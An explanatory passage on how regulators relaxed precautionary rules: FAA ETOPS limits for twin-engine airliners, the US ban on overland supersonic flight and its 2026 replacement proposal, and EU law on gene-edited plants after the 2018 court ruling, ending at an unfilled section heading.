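The FAA exempted three-engine jets in 1964, when the Boeing 727 entered service, because the agency reasoned that a three-engine jet that loses one engine can keep flying if it loses another. Twins stayed under the rule for another 21 years, but for about half that time hardly any twin-engine airliner could have benefited from a looser one. The first that clearly could was the Airbus A300 of 1974, which airlines were flying across the North Atlantic by 1976 under ICAO's limit. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) says the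 rule's premise changed later still, with the very reliable twins of the 1980s. The rule therefore outlasted its original reason by about ten years at most, if one counts only the aircraft it held back.

Airlines had a strong reason to want the rule changed. DeSantis cites an estimate that a flight from St. Louis to Paris cost $56,000 in a 370-passenger Boeing 747 and $30,000 in a 190-passenger, twin-engine Boeing 767. The cost per seat was nearly the same, but an airline could fill the 767 on routes that would leave a 747 half empty.

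### Resistance from regulators and pilots

The FAA had made small exceptions in 1977, when it let twins fly up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean, where airports were plentiful and the weather was mild. It was much less willing to make exceptions over the Atlantic. When Boeing raised the idea in 1980, the FAA's head, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

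Helms was concerned with what happens after an engine fails, rather than how often engines fail. The jet has to descend, possibly into air where ice forms, and the remaining engine must keep it flying while also powering the electrical and hydraulic systems and the de-icing. This was a good objection, and better engines did not resolve it. Boeing addressed it by giving the 767 a fourth source of electrical power and a cargo fire system that could last through a long diversion. Helms had reportedly softened his position by the time he left office in January 1984.

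Pilots had a similar worry. A British pilots' representative said a looser rule would amount to permitting single-engine passenger flights over water, when regulators did not allow such flights even over land. The international pilots' federation was willing to accept long twin-engine flights on conditions, but it wanted the conditions to cover three- and four-engine aircraft too.

Manufacturers tended to take positions that suited their products. McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, called the proposal a "totally new risk" that no economic gain could justify. Boeing, which had one, supplied much of the evidence for the change. Its commercial interest was a reason to check its figures, which the FAA could do because others also kept records of engine shutdowns.

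### How an aircraft type qualifies

On 1 February 1985 a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route that took it up to 75 minutes from an airport. Eleven FAA officials were on board to watch the engine readings. The FAA formally allowed 120 minutes that June and 180 minutes in December 1988. In this staged relaxation, the agency loosened the rule in steps, each conditional on measured performance at the step before.

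Under the system described in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the manufacturer first had to show that the aircraft could survive a long diversion. The aircraft needed at least three independent generators. If it relied on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine, that unit had to be able to start after hours in the cold at high altitude. The cargo fire system had to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

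The FAA then examined the service record of that aircraft with that engine, normally after at least 250,000 engine hours. It looked for the cause of every shutdown and listed the repairs and design changes that would prevent a repeat. Airlines had to make those changes before using the aircraft on ETOPS routes.

The main measure was the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine hours.

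| Limit | Maximum shutdown rate for the aircraft type | Experience an airline normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | About 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes, and for more than 240 minutes, two years' experience |

A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine hours. The FAA calculates it over the past 12 months for all aircraft of the type, including those that never fly far from an airport. A single airline's rate can be misleading if its fleet is small. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 and puts the airline above 0.01 for a year. A fleet of 100 flying the same hours per aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01. The FAA therefore said it would not revoke an airline's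 approval for a high rate alone. It would first look for a common cause or a weakness in the airline's maintenance.

### What the airline has to do

An airline needs its own approval, because a good engine can fail after bad maintenance. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) lists 14 additions to an airline's normal maintenance programme. Mechanics make a special check before each ETOPS flight, track how much oil each engine uses, and verify that a repair has fixed the fault. The airline also has to limit "dual maintenance", in which the same mistake could affect both engines. Airlines commonly do this by having different mechanics work on each engine.

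Before departure, dispatchers choose diversion airports along the route and check that the forecast weather there is good enough for landing. The aircraft must also carry enough fuel for the worst likely case, a loss of cabin pressure halfway across an ocean. The crew would then have to descend to about 10,000 feet, where jets burn much more fuel per mile, and might have only one engine working.

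Airlines could later shorten the waiting periods by proving their procedures in other ways. Boeing describes an accelerated route under which a new operator can receive approval for up to 180 minutes when its aircraft enters service.

### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose a twin flies for eight hours, its engines just meet the 0.02 standard, and every diversion takes three hours. The chance that one of the two engines stops during the flight is

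2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032

The chance that the other stops during the three-hour diversion is

3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

Multiplying them gives about 2 in 100 million. In 2004 airlines made more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day. If all of them had been like this one, two independent failures would have occurred about once in 140 years.

The same calculation allows a comparison with the piston era.

| Engines | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Diversion | Chance of two independent failures in an eight-hour flight |
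|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines of 1952 | 0.25 | 1 hour | 1 in 1 million |
| 120-minute standard | 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180-minute standard | 0.02 | 3 hours | 1 in 52 million |
| Standard beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 1 in 114 million |

A jet that meets the 0.01 standard is thus over 100 times less likely than a 1952 twin to suffer two independent failures, even though it may be five and a half times as far from an airport in flying time. This is because the risk rises with the square of the shutdown rate but only in direct proportion to the diversion time. Halving the rate therefore allows four times the diversion time at the same risk.

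The estimate is conservative in one way, since most of a flight is much closer to an airport than the maximum diversion distance. The FAA's 2003 model used the average diversion distance along the route for this reason. The estimate is less conservative in assuming that the second engine is no more likely to fail when it has to work harder and, most importantly, that the two failures are independent.

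### When one mistake stops every engine

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. Mechanics had fitted new metal-fragment detectors to all three engines of the Lockheed L-1011 without the seals that keep the oil in. The crew shut down one engine as its oil ran low and turned back, and then the other two stopped. The aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine and landed with only that engine running.

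At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of three engines failing independently in the same hour is about 1 in 125 trillion. But the mechanics had made the same mistake on all three engines, so the third engine gave little protection. The 60-minute rule would not have helped much either, because an aircraft without power cannot fly for an hour to an airport.

Engines also share fuel. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with about half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion error, ran out, and glided to a former air force base. Boeing's Dick Taylor argued that more engines would not have helped, since they would all have run dry. He was right, but the case also showed that a calculation of independent failures accounts for little of the total risk.

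Air Transat Flight 236 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic on 24 August 2001, on its way from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people. Mechanics had installed mismatched parts during an engine change, and a fuel line had rubbed against a hydraulic line until the fuel line cracked. The pilots saw that one side of the aircraft had less fuel than the other but did not realise there was a leak. They opened a valve between the two sides, which sent fuel from the intact side towards the leak. Both engines stopped, and the Airbus A330 glided for about 19 minutes to the Azores.

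The FAA described this flight and the Air Canada flight without naming them, and called both landings "extremely lucky". Its 2007 rule requires an alarm that warns pilots of low fuel while they can still reach an airport. But the rule exempted existing twin-engine designs for approvals to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. So an A330 could keep flying many of the same routes without the alarm.

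Shared causes account for a growing part of the remaining risk as engines improve. If one flight in 10 million lost both engines to a single cause, that would be about five times the risk of both failing independently at the 180-minute standard. Defense Daily warned that a report proposing to tidy up the long-range rules might underplay both this hazard and electrical faults that start fires. Nobody has a shared-cause rate as reliable as the shutdown rate, because such events are rare and each one is different. The best defences are routine precautions, such as using a different mechanic for each engine and checking the fuel twice.

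### From 120 minutes to 180

By 1987 manufacturers and airlines wanted a 180-minute limit, partly because 120 minutes was too short for flights from the American mainland to Hawaii. A longer limit could also improve safety by letting a crew bypass a nearby airport with a storm overhead and divert to a better one farther away.

The FAA had commissioned an outside review, *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* (Simpson and Ausrotas, 1987). As DeSantis recounts, the reviewers complained that the agency had never clearly stated how it assessed the risk. The limits were set in minutes of flight in still air, but a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, perhaps beyond the time the cargo fire system would last. The FAA also did not require airlines to practise long flights on one engine, so passengers might be on board the first time a crew tried the procedure.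 The agency at first refused to give the report to the American pilots' union and released it a year later, in April 1988.

Commercial pressure was strong by then. In January 1988, three 767s diverted within four days because of engine trouble. The next month, a new FAA administrator nevertheless told his staff to speed up the 180-minute decision. The final terms were still stricter than those for 120 minutes, cutting the permitted shutdown rate by more than half and requiring longer-lasting fire protection.

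In March 2003, a United Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles tested the limit. It lost an engine over the Pacific because a bearing failed, and flew on the other for 177 minutes against headwinds to reach Hawaii.

### Approving the Boeing 777 before it had a record

Under the 1988 terms, an airline that bought a new twin might have to wait two years to use its full range. This was a serious problem for the 777, since its four-engine rival, the Airbus A340, could cross the Pacific on delivery. Boeing therefore asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service.

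Boeing had to show, in place of a service record, that the design avoided faults that had stopped engines on earlier aircraft. It ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and flew eight three-hour diversions on a single engine. The FAA also required a system for reporting and fixing any problem found during or after testing. A member of the American pilots' union called the plan "a pure marketing ploy", and Airbus warned that one or two dramatic diversions could turn the public against ETOPS.

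The sceptics were right that the flight tests, though able to find design faults, could not measure the shutdown rate. The 777 flew a little over 3,000 hours in tests, or about 6,000 engine hours, while the standard was one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Engines that shut down five times as often as the standard allowed would still have had a better than even chance of getting through the tests without a shutdown.

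The FAA drew some confidence from the Airbus A320. Four months after the aircraft entered service, its engines' shutdown rate was 0.14, seven times the limit for 180-minute approval, but the rate was high because the fleet was small. The engines had only two shutdowns in their first two years. The agency concluded that a new engine could be reliable from the start. The A320's record showed that this was possible, but not that it would be true of the 777's engines.

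The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes in May 1995. European regulators offered 120 minutes at first and required 20,000 hours of service with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines, or 50,000 with General Electric's all-new design, before they would allow 180. United, the first operator, also kept to 120 minutes for a few months to reassure its pilots. The 777 later had a very good record. Europe's extra step would have cost airlines little and would have supplied evidence from airline service, which the tests could not.

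### The 2007 rule and the longest limits

In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes over the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. Its 2007 rule made approvals of 240 minutes or more possible. The advisers who drafted it had concluded that, at a shutdown rate of 0.01, independent engine failures no longer justified limiting the distance, but that other concerns did, such as fire protection, fuel and the condition of remote airports.

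Those dangers do not depend on the number of engines. Boeing counted 73 cases between 1980 and 2000 in which its aircraft lost cabin pressure at cruising height, and 33 of them involved aircraft with three or four engines. Boeing also calculated that a modern four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight would not have enough fuel to reach its origin or destination if it lost pressure between about 7 and 12½ hours after take-off. The FAA therefore extended many ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with more than two engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

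Operators and makers of aircraft with more than two engines objected that 35 years of safe flying had shown the new requirements were unnecessary. Boeing, whose main long-range product was a twin, had supplied evidence for regulating its competitors. The FAA partly gave way, dropping the extra maintenance programme for these aircraft and exempting their all-cargo flights from nearly all the requirements, because it could not justify the cost. It estimated that the whole rule would cost $20.9 million over 16 years, which is small compared with the price of a single airliner.

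Air New Zealand made the first flight under the 240-minute limit in 2011, from Los Angeles to Auckland. The 180-minute limit already allowed the route, and the longer one only made the path slightly more direct. The FAA approved the 777 for 330 minutes in the same year. The Boeing 787 did not get 330-minute approval until it had the new low-fuel warnings. In 2014 European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes, which covers almost every route an airline might want to fly. American regulations still require special approval for a twin to go beyond 60 minutes.

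### The safety record

Airlines have made millions of ETOPS flights. DeSantis argues that up to 2013 no aircraft had been lost on one to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. Since then, no twin appears to have been lost to independent engine failures over an ocean. His claim depends partly on which accidents one counts. In 2008 a British Airways 777 lost power in both engines on its approach to London, when ice blocked the fuel, and came down just short of the runway. He excludes it because the accident happened during landing, but the ice had built up during a long flight from Beijing. If it had blocked the fuel earlier, the aircraft might have been hours from an airport.

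The FAA reports that shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower after 1985, half the rate it had once thought the industry could achieve, and it credits ETOPS with much of the improvement. Airlines also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. At a 1991 seminar they put the average cost of one shutdown at $850,000, more than an aircraft's typical yearly profit. United began using ETOPS maintenance on its four-engine 747s, although the rules did not require it, and had far fewer shutdowns.

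### Why this rule could change

An engine shutdown is easy to recognise, and by the 1980s airlines were recording enough of them to estimate a rate. Boeing could therefore argue about that rate, which its opponents could check. The FAA's ban on overland supersonic flight, by contrast, gave manufacturers no noise level to meet.

The FAA could also allow 120 minutes through guidance, without rewriting the rule or asking Congress, because the regulation barred twins from flying more than 60 minutes from an airport "unless authorized by the Administrator". The FDA had no such power under the Delaney Clause. But the FAA then ran a worldwide system through exceptions for 22 years. The FAA's *Extended Range Operations with two-Engine Aircraft* (2000), which includes its advisers' final report of 2002, says that such powers exist for unusual circumstances and should not replace proper regulations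 for long. A letter on the American pilots' union's letterhead supported the new rules as a "definite enhancement" of safety.

Finally, each extension was less risky because the FAA could reverse it. In April 2018 it cut the diversion limit for some 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, after inspectors found cracked compressor blades. The agency feared that if one engine stopped, the extra strain of a long diversion could break the blades in the other. Airlines kept the planes flying, but on routes closer to land, while Rolls-Royce redesigned the blades.

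## The US ban on overland supersonic flight, 1973 to 2026

While the FAA let twin-engine airliners fly further from land, it kept its ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. The ban mainly protects people from noise and property damage, since a sonic boom can startle people and break windows but rarely injures anyone. It still belongs with the other safety rules because the FAA adopted it as a precaution when nobody knew how much exposure to sonic booms people would accept, and the ban then made that harder to find out.

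### What a sonic boom is

A moving aircraft pushes air aside, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound, about 760 mph at sea level. An aircraft that flies faster outruns the disturbance and compresses the air into shock waves along its nose, wings and tail. Loubeau (2023), a NASA researcher, explains that these shock waves normally merge on the way down into one from the nose and one from the tail. Engineers call the result an N-wave because the pressure jumps, falls steadily to below normal, and jumps back, which forms an N on a graph.

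The boom follows the aircraft while it is supersonic. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* cites a 1970 estimate that people could hear it across a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. If the strip were 50 miles wide, the boom from a 2,000-mile supersonic flight would cover 100,000 square miles, nearly the area of Colorado.

The usual measure of a boom's strength is overpressure, the peak rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf).

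| Pressure | psf | Pascals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal air pressure at sea level | about 2,117 | about 101,000 |
| Concorde's boom at Mach 2 and 52,000 feet | 1.94 | 93 |
| Bass felt near the speakers at a concert | 0.14 | 6.5 |
| Limit the FAA proposed in 2026 | 0.11 | 5.3 |

The Concorde figure, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) takes from NASA, is only about 0.1% of normal air pressure. But the pressure rises within a few milliseconds, so it sounds like a crack of thunder. A slower rise of the same size would sound much quieter, so overpressure alone is a poor guide to loudness.

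### Oklahoma City, 1964

In February 1964 the FAA began a six-month trial in Oklahoma City to find out whether people would put up with regular booms. Military jets made eight a day, starting at 7 am. The agency logged more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 damage claims, and the city council asked it to stop. Popular Science reports these results from a University of Chicago survey:

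| Response | Early in the trial | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 56% |
| Could live with eight booms a day | 91% | 73% |

The FAA took it as good news that 73% found the booms acceptable. But if people under a busy air route felt the same way, 2.7 million out of every 10 million would find them unacceptable. Residents also didn't seem to be getting used to the booms, which may be partly because the booms became stronger during the trial. Nearly four in ten believed the booms had damaged their homes.

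The trial was good evidence against booms like Concorde's. It says little about how people would react to much weaker ones.

### A speed limit instead of a noise limit

Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after the physicist William Shurcliff led a campaign against sonic booms. Two years later, the FAA barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the local speed of sound, over the United States without special permission.

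The FAA said at the time that it did not object to speed itself. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to replace the ban, gives two reasons for the original rule. The technology of the day could not adequately monitor or control sonic booms, and researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure. A speed limit avoided both problems. It was also easy to enforce, since an aircraft's instruments record its speed, whereas checking its noise would require microphones along the route.

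The drawback is that the ban, like a hazard-based rule, also covers supersonic aircraft that nobody on the ground can hear. This hardly mattered for the first thirty years, when no manufacturer had a quiet supersonic aircraft to sell. The case for treating all supersonic aircraft alike has weakened mainly since 2003, when a government-funded test with a reshaped fighter jet showed that design could soften a sonic boom.

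### How the ban held back its own revision

Airlines could win a staged relaxation of the rules for twin-engine aircraft with data from routes they already flew, but subsonic flights produce no evidence about sonic booms. Without regular supersonic flights over towns, researchers could not learn how people would respond to quieter booms, so the FAA had little basis for setting a noise limit. Manufacturers therefore had no limit to design to, and a company that developed a quiet supersonic airliner would have risked the FAA never making it legal.

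The FAA revisited its rules for supersonic aircraft in 1986, when it asked for information about future designs. In 1990 it proposed take-off and landing noise limits for them, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research.

But the ban was only one obstacle. It never applied to military aircraft, so the government could have run more trials like the one in Oklahoma City. Supersonic airliners are also expensive to fly. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says they burn seven to nine times as much fuel as ordinary aircraft. Congress had stopped funding the American supersonic airliner before the ban existed.

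Companies rarely even asked to make test flights. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours deregulation, quotes a 2019 FAA statement that the agency had received "only a handful of inquiries since 1973". The number may have been low because the ban discouraged companies or because they saw no market.

### Permission for test flights

A special flight authorisation allows a company to make a limited number of supersonic flights in a test area. The FAA created these permits in 1973 partly so that someone could one day show that a supersonic aircraft need not send a boom to the ground. By July 2026 it had issued four, by its own count:

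- SpaceShipOne, a rocket-powered craft, in 2003
- a Gulfstream business jet in 2010
- Boom Supersonic's XB-1, a small test aircraft, in 2024
- Hermeus's uncrewed Quarterhorse in 2026

Getting FAA approval could be slow. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that Boom waited more than a year while the FAA prepared an environmental assessment and took public comments. Hermeus waited less than three months, because it planned to fly over an Army missile range and the FAA could reuse the Army's 2010 study.

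Boom had earlier asked the FAA to presume that test flights meeting certain conditions would cause no significant noise. The FAA (2021) refused, partly because the company's evidence came from other craft, Concorde and SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. The flights that needed permission would have provided the most relevant evidence. In August 2026 the agency adopted a military exclusion that exempts certain test flights from a full environmental review.

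Flights under the permits have produced useful engineering results. On 10 February 2025 the XB-1 flew faster than sound without its boom reaching the ground. But the test areas are isolated, so such flights provide almost no evidence about what residents of a town would tolerate.

### NASA's X-59

NASA developed the X-59 to supply that evidence. Its shape is meant to keep shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump. The civil ban does not apply to it because it is a government aircraft.

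NASA's X-59 first flew in October 2025. Aerospace Testing International reports that it first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026 and a week later reached its planned mission conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. These flights do not yet show that the aircraft is quiet. NASA still had to measure its sound, then fly it over selected communities and ask residents what they thought of the sound.

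Even a good result from the X-59 would leave some doubt about airliners, which are much larger and heavier. The results may also come too late for the FAA, which is under orders to set final noise standards by June 2027. In July 2026 the agency expected X-59 testing to continue over the next few years.

### The proposal of July 2026

Those orders come from Executive Order 14304, which President Trump signed on 6 June 2025. The order also required the FAA to repeal the overland ban and set an interim noise standard. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) puts the repeal deadline at 3 December 2025. The FAA missed that deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026.

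Unlike the ban, the proposed rule would be performance-based. It would let civil aircraft fly supersonic over land if the overpressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 psf. An operator would have to show the FAA, through measurements or modelling, that it could meet the limit, but would not then need permission for each flight or route.

The FAA expects the first operators to use a technique called Mach cutoff, which works because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. The speed of sound is about 660 mph at cruising height and about 760 mph near the ground. An aircraft flying at 740 mph is supersonic at cruising height, but its boom bends upwards on entering the warmer air below. In suitable weather the boom never reaches the ground, leaving only a faint rumble that NASA compared to background street noise.

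In still air, Mach cutoff works up to about Mach 1.15, the ratio of the speed of sound at the ground (760 mph) to the speed of sound at cruising altitude (660 mph). At 740 mph, an aircraft would cover 2,500 miles in about 3 hours 20 minutes, roughly an hour less than an ordinary airliner at 560 mph. Concorde's Mach 2 would remain illegal over land. An operator would also need accurate weather data for the whole route, because wind and temperature change the maximum speed.

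The FAA estimates that the change would save $2.4 million in paperwork over five years. The agency assumes that companies would otherwise apply for 15 special authorisations in three years, although it has granted only four since 1973. Any large benefit would have to come from new aircraft and faster travel, which the FAA did not try to value.

### Where 0.11 came from

The FAA based the number on two studies. In the first, NASA flew a supersonic aircraft under Mach cutoff conditions and measured the pressure that still reached the ground. The second, a 1980 Transportation Department study, recorded faint "secondary" booms in New England from Concorde flights offshore. These booms had travelled through the upper atmosphere, which can bend sound back down far from the aircraft. From these data, the FAA chose 0.11 psf as the level at which only the rumble and unheard secondary booms remained.

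The limit is therefore based on what Mach cutoff can achieve. The FAA acknowledges that it lacks the data to determine "a tolerable level of sonic boom". Its choice is still defensible, because a regulator does not need a survey to permit flights that people can barely hear. It is less clear how residents would feel about a faint rumble many times a day, and Popular Science notes that the proposal came before any community tests of the new technology.

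The FAA gave two reasons for the ban in 1973, that booms could not be controlled and that no acceptable level was known. The first has partly lapsed, but the second still holds. The new limit could also repeat the old rule's main fault on a smaller scale, because it would forbid a thump above 0.11 psf from an aircraft like the X-59 even if residents did not mind it.

### Objections

Acousticians object that the FAA chose the wrong measure, overpressure, which does not measure how quickly the pressure rises, how long the boom lasts or which frequencies it contains. De Vries (2026) reports in *The FAA’s Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* that experts working with ICAO considered about 70 measures in 2014 and set overpressure aside early. NASA researchers concluded in 2016 that overpressure alone could not adequately describe Mach cutoff. Many specialists prefer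 perceived level, which weights sound according to human hearing and which NASA uses for the X-59.

This objection is probably less serious for the interim limit than for a permanent one. A boom shaped like Concorde's but reduced to 0.11 psf would have about an eighteenth of the pressure, or 25 decibels less. That would lower Concorde's perceived level from roughly 105 decibels to about 80, not far above NASA's target of 75 for the X-59. A limit this low should prevent very loud booms, whatever their shape. But if the FAA later changes the measure, aircraft designed for the first standard might fail the second.

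Earthjustice and the Sierra Club asked the FAA to keep the ban. They argue that repeal would breach the agency's legal duty to protect the public from aircraft noise and sonic booms. A Sierra Club lawyer said the government was acting "not because the science has changed". She is right that evidence on public tolerance has barely improved, but engineers now know more about keeping booms off the ground. The groups' warning about booms spreading for tens of miles applies mainly to flights that would still be illegal. Their concern about fuel and emissions is stronger, though it was not the FAA's reason for the 1973 rule.

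The Competitive Enterprise Institute supports repeal but criticises the proposed interim limit for having no review date. The executive order requires periodic review only of the final standard. The institute wants the FAA to reassess the interim limit after three years and consider allowing louder booms that communities have found acceptable. This seems sensible because the agency chose the limit with admittedly incomplete data. The institute also warns that changing weather could force operators to leave large safety margins, reducing the number of usable routes.

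### Still in force in December 2026

The public comment period closed on 17 August 2026. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule by the start of December, so the 1973 ban still applies. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency also planned to propose take-off and landing standards later in 2026 and hoped to finish both rules by mid-2027. Manufacturers will also need the take-off and landing standards before they can certify an airliner.

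Congress could act separately. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate. According to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026), the bill would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights without special authorisation as long as no boom reaches the ground. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. ICAO is developing an international standard for low-boom aircraft in cruise but does not expect to complete it until 2031.

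## EU law on modified organisms and the gene-editing ruling, 1990 to 2026

In 1990, European lawmakers knew little about how genetically modified organisms (GMOs) would behave outdoors, so they regulated them by how scientists had made them, much as the FAA banned supersonic speed over land because it could not set a limit on noise. Newer techniques can make genetic changes so small that they also occur in nature, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules covered organisms made this way. In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that will exempt many plants made with these techniques, starting in July 2028.

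### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

DNA is a long chain of chemical units called nucleotides, and a mutation is a change in their order. Soon after Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in flies, breeders began causing mutations in plants on purpose. In random mutagenesis, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, grow thousands of plants and keep the few with a useful new trait. Golden Promise, a barley that brewers and distillers used for decades, came from seed treated with gamma rays. Chemical treatment can leave thousands of mutations in a single wheat plant. The breeder does not choose which genes change and rarely learns about most of the changes.

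Transgenesis, which scientists developed for plants in the 1980s, adds a gene from a species that could not breed with the plant. The only modified crop European farmers still grow commercially is a maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars.

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few nucleotides, which can switch a gene off. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) repeats a comparison of CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel by Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors. Breeders often add foreign DNA that lets the plant's cells make the cutting protein and then breed that DNA out, so the finished plant may contain none.

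### The exemption for mutagenesis

The 1990 directive and its 2001 replacement define a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Whether the rules apply therefore depends on how the organism was made. Anyone who wants to plant a GMO outdoors or sell it needs official consent, given after a risk assessment. Later laws added strict rules on tracing and labelling.

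Both directives treated mutagenesis as a form of genetic modification and then exempted it. Under the 2001 directive, the exemption applies only if the breeder does not use "recombinant nucleic acid molecules", meaning DNA or RNA joined in a laboratory. According to a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, the exempt techniques are those with conventional uses and "a long safety record". That was sensible, since farmers had grown mutant varieties for decades without evident harm. But the list of exempt techniques contains only the word "mutagenesis", with no mention of a safety record.

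### Two readings of one word

In 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, and eight other associations challenged France's exemption for mutagenesis. They were particularly worried about crops bred to tolerate herbicides. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to read the directive.

Michal Bobek, an advocate general advising the court, favoured a broad exemption in January 2018. According to Scottish Legal News' *AG Bobek*, he reasoned that a general category such as mutagenesis should include all the techniques that belong to it at the time of the case. He found nothing in the directive's history or logic that limited the category to the methods of 2001. Allen & Overy's *AG opinion organisms obtained by mutagenesis are exempted from GMO directive* points out that edited plants would still have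 had to meet the condition about recombinant molecules to qualify.

The court disagreed in its July 2018 ruling in Case C-528/16. It held that mutagenesis produces GMOs because it alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. It then used the recital to limit the exemption to techniques with a long safety record. Gene editing did not qualify because it had appeared or mostly developed after 2001.

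The judges also thought the risks of the new techniques might prove similar to those of transgenesis, because a direct change to a plant's DNA can have the same effect as adding a foreign gene, and breeders can now produce new varieties much faster. Exempting plants made with these techniques would therefore conflict with the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers may act against a possible serious harm before scientists have proved it. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-528/16* (2018), adds that member states may regulate even the exempt organisms if they respect EU law.

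The argument about speed has some merit, because faster breeding leaves less time to notice a problem. But it applies to the techniques in general, and the court did not separately consider a plant with one small change. Bocken (2021), in *The legal status of genome editing*, lists other points that scientists and lawyers still dispute, including whether the court got the science right and whether lawmakers intended this result.

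American judges had followed the words of the Delaney Clause even where they thought the result unwise, whereas the European judges used a statement of purpose to narrow a plain word. Both arrived at the stricter reading. The European ruling also created a difficulty like the one with sonic booms, because a technique needs a long safety record to escape the GMO rules, but those rules discourage the use that would create one. Breeders could build that record in other countries, though the court did not explain how long it would have to be.

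The ruling took effect at once. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, had been growing a gene-edited cabbage that Swedish officials did not regard as a GMO. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature* (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018).

### The 2023 ruling on cells in a dish

Breeders can also apply radiation or chemicals to plant cells in a laboratory dish and then grow whole plants from them. In 2020 the Conseil d'État, relying on the 2018 ruling, decided that this in vitro form of random mutagenesis fell under the GMO rules. FeedNavigator's *Top EU court removes plant gene modification technique* (2023) reports that the French authorities did not carry out the decision, so the associations went back to court seeking a financial penalty. The Conseil d'État then sent a second set of questions to the EU court.

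In February 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) that a technique breeders have long used safely on whole plants stays exempt when they use it on cells.

Two farming organisations close to the case reacted in opposite ways. European Coordination Via Campesina predicted a "massive flood" of unlabelled and untested GMOs in *Dangerous and contradictory decision from EU Court of Justice on GMOs* (2023). IFOAM Organics Europe, in *European Court of Justice decision on ‘in vitro’ mutagenesis strengthens 2018 ruling*, welcomed confirmation that the directive covered gene editing. Each described part of the outcome, which was that breeders needed no GMO approval for random mutations made by irradiating cells but did need it for changing a single known nucleotide.

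### How much did the 2018 ruling cost?

Approval of a modified crop in the EU usually takes several years. A 2011 survey for the biotechnology industry put the worldwide cost of developing one new trait at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. The survey covered large companies selling transgenic crops in many countries, and nobody seems to have measured the regulatory cost for a plant with one small edit. But even $3.5 million, a tenth of the surveyed regulatory cost, could rule out work on a minor vegetable or a project at a small breeding company.

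Most of the decline in European crop biotechnology came before the ruling. Applications for field trials of modified plants fell from more than a hundred in 2009 to around ten a year by the mid-2010s. In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. American and Chinese applicants already dominated agricultural CRISPR patents by 2018.

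There is some direct evidence that the ruling made things worse. In a survey by Euroseeds, the seed industry's association, about 40% of smaller companies and a third of large ones said they had stopped or reduced their work on the new techniques after the ruling. Only about 60 companies took part, and they were lobbying for a new law, which gave them a reason to emphasise the damage. The ruling probably prevented a recovery that gene editing might have brought, since Bobek's reading would have let many small edits avoid the costs that had already driven away transgenic research.

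### From the ruling to a new law

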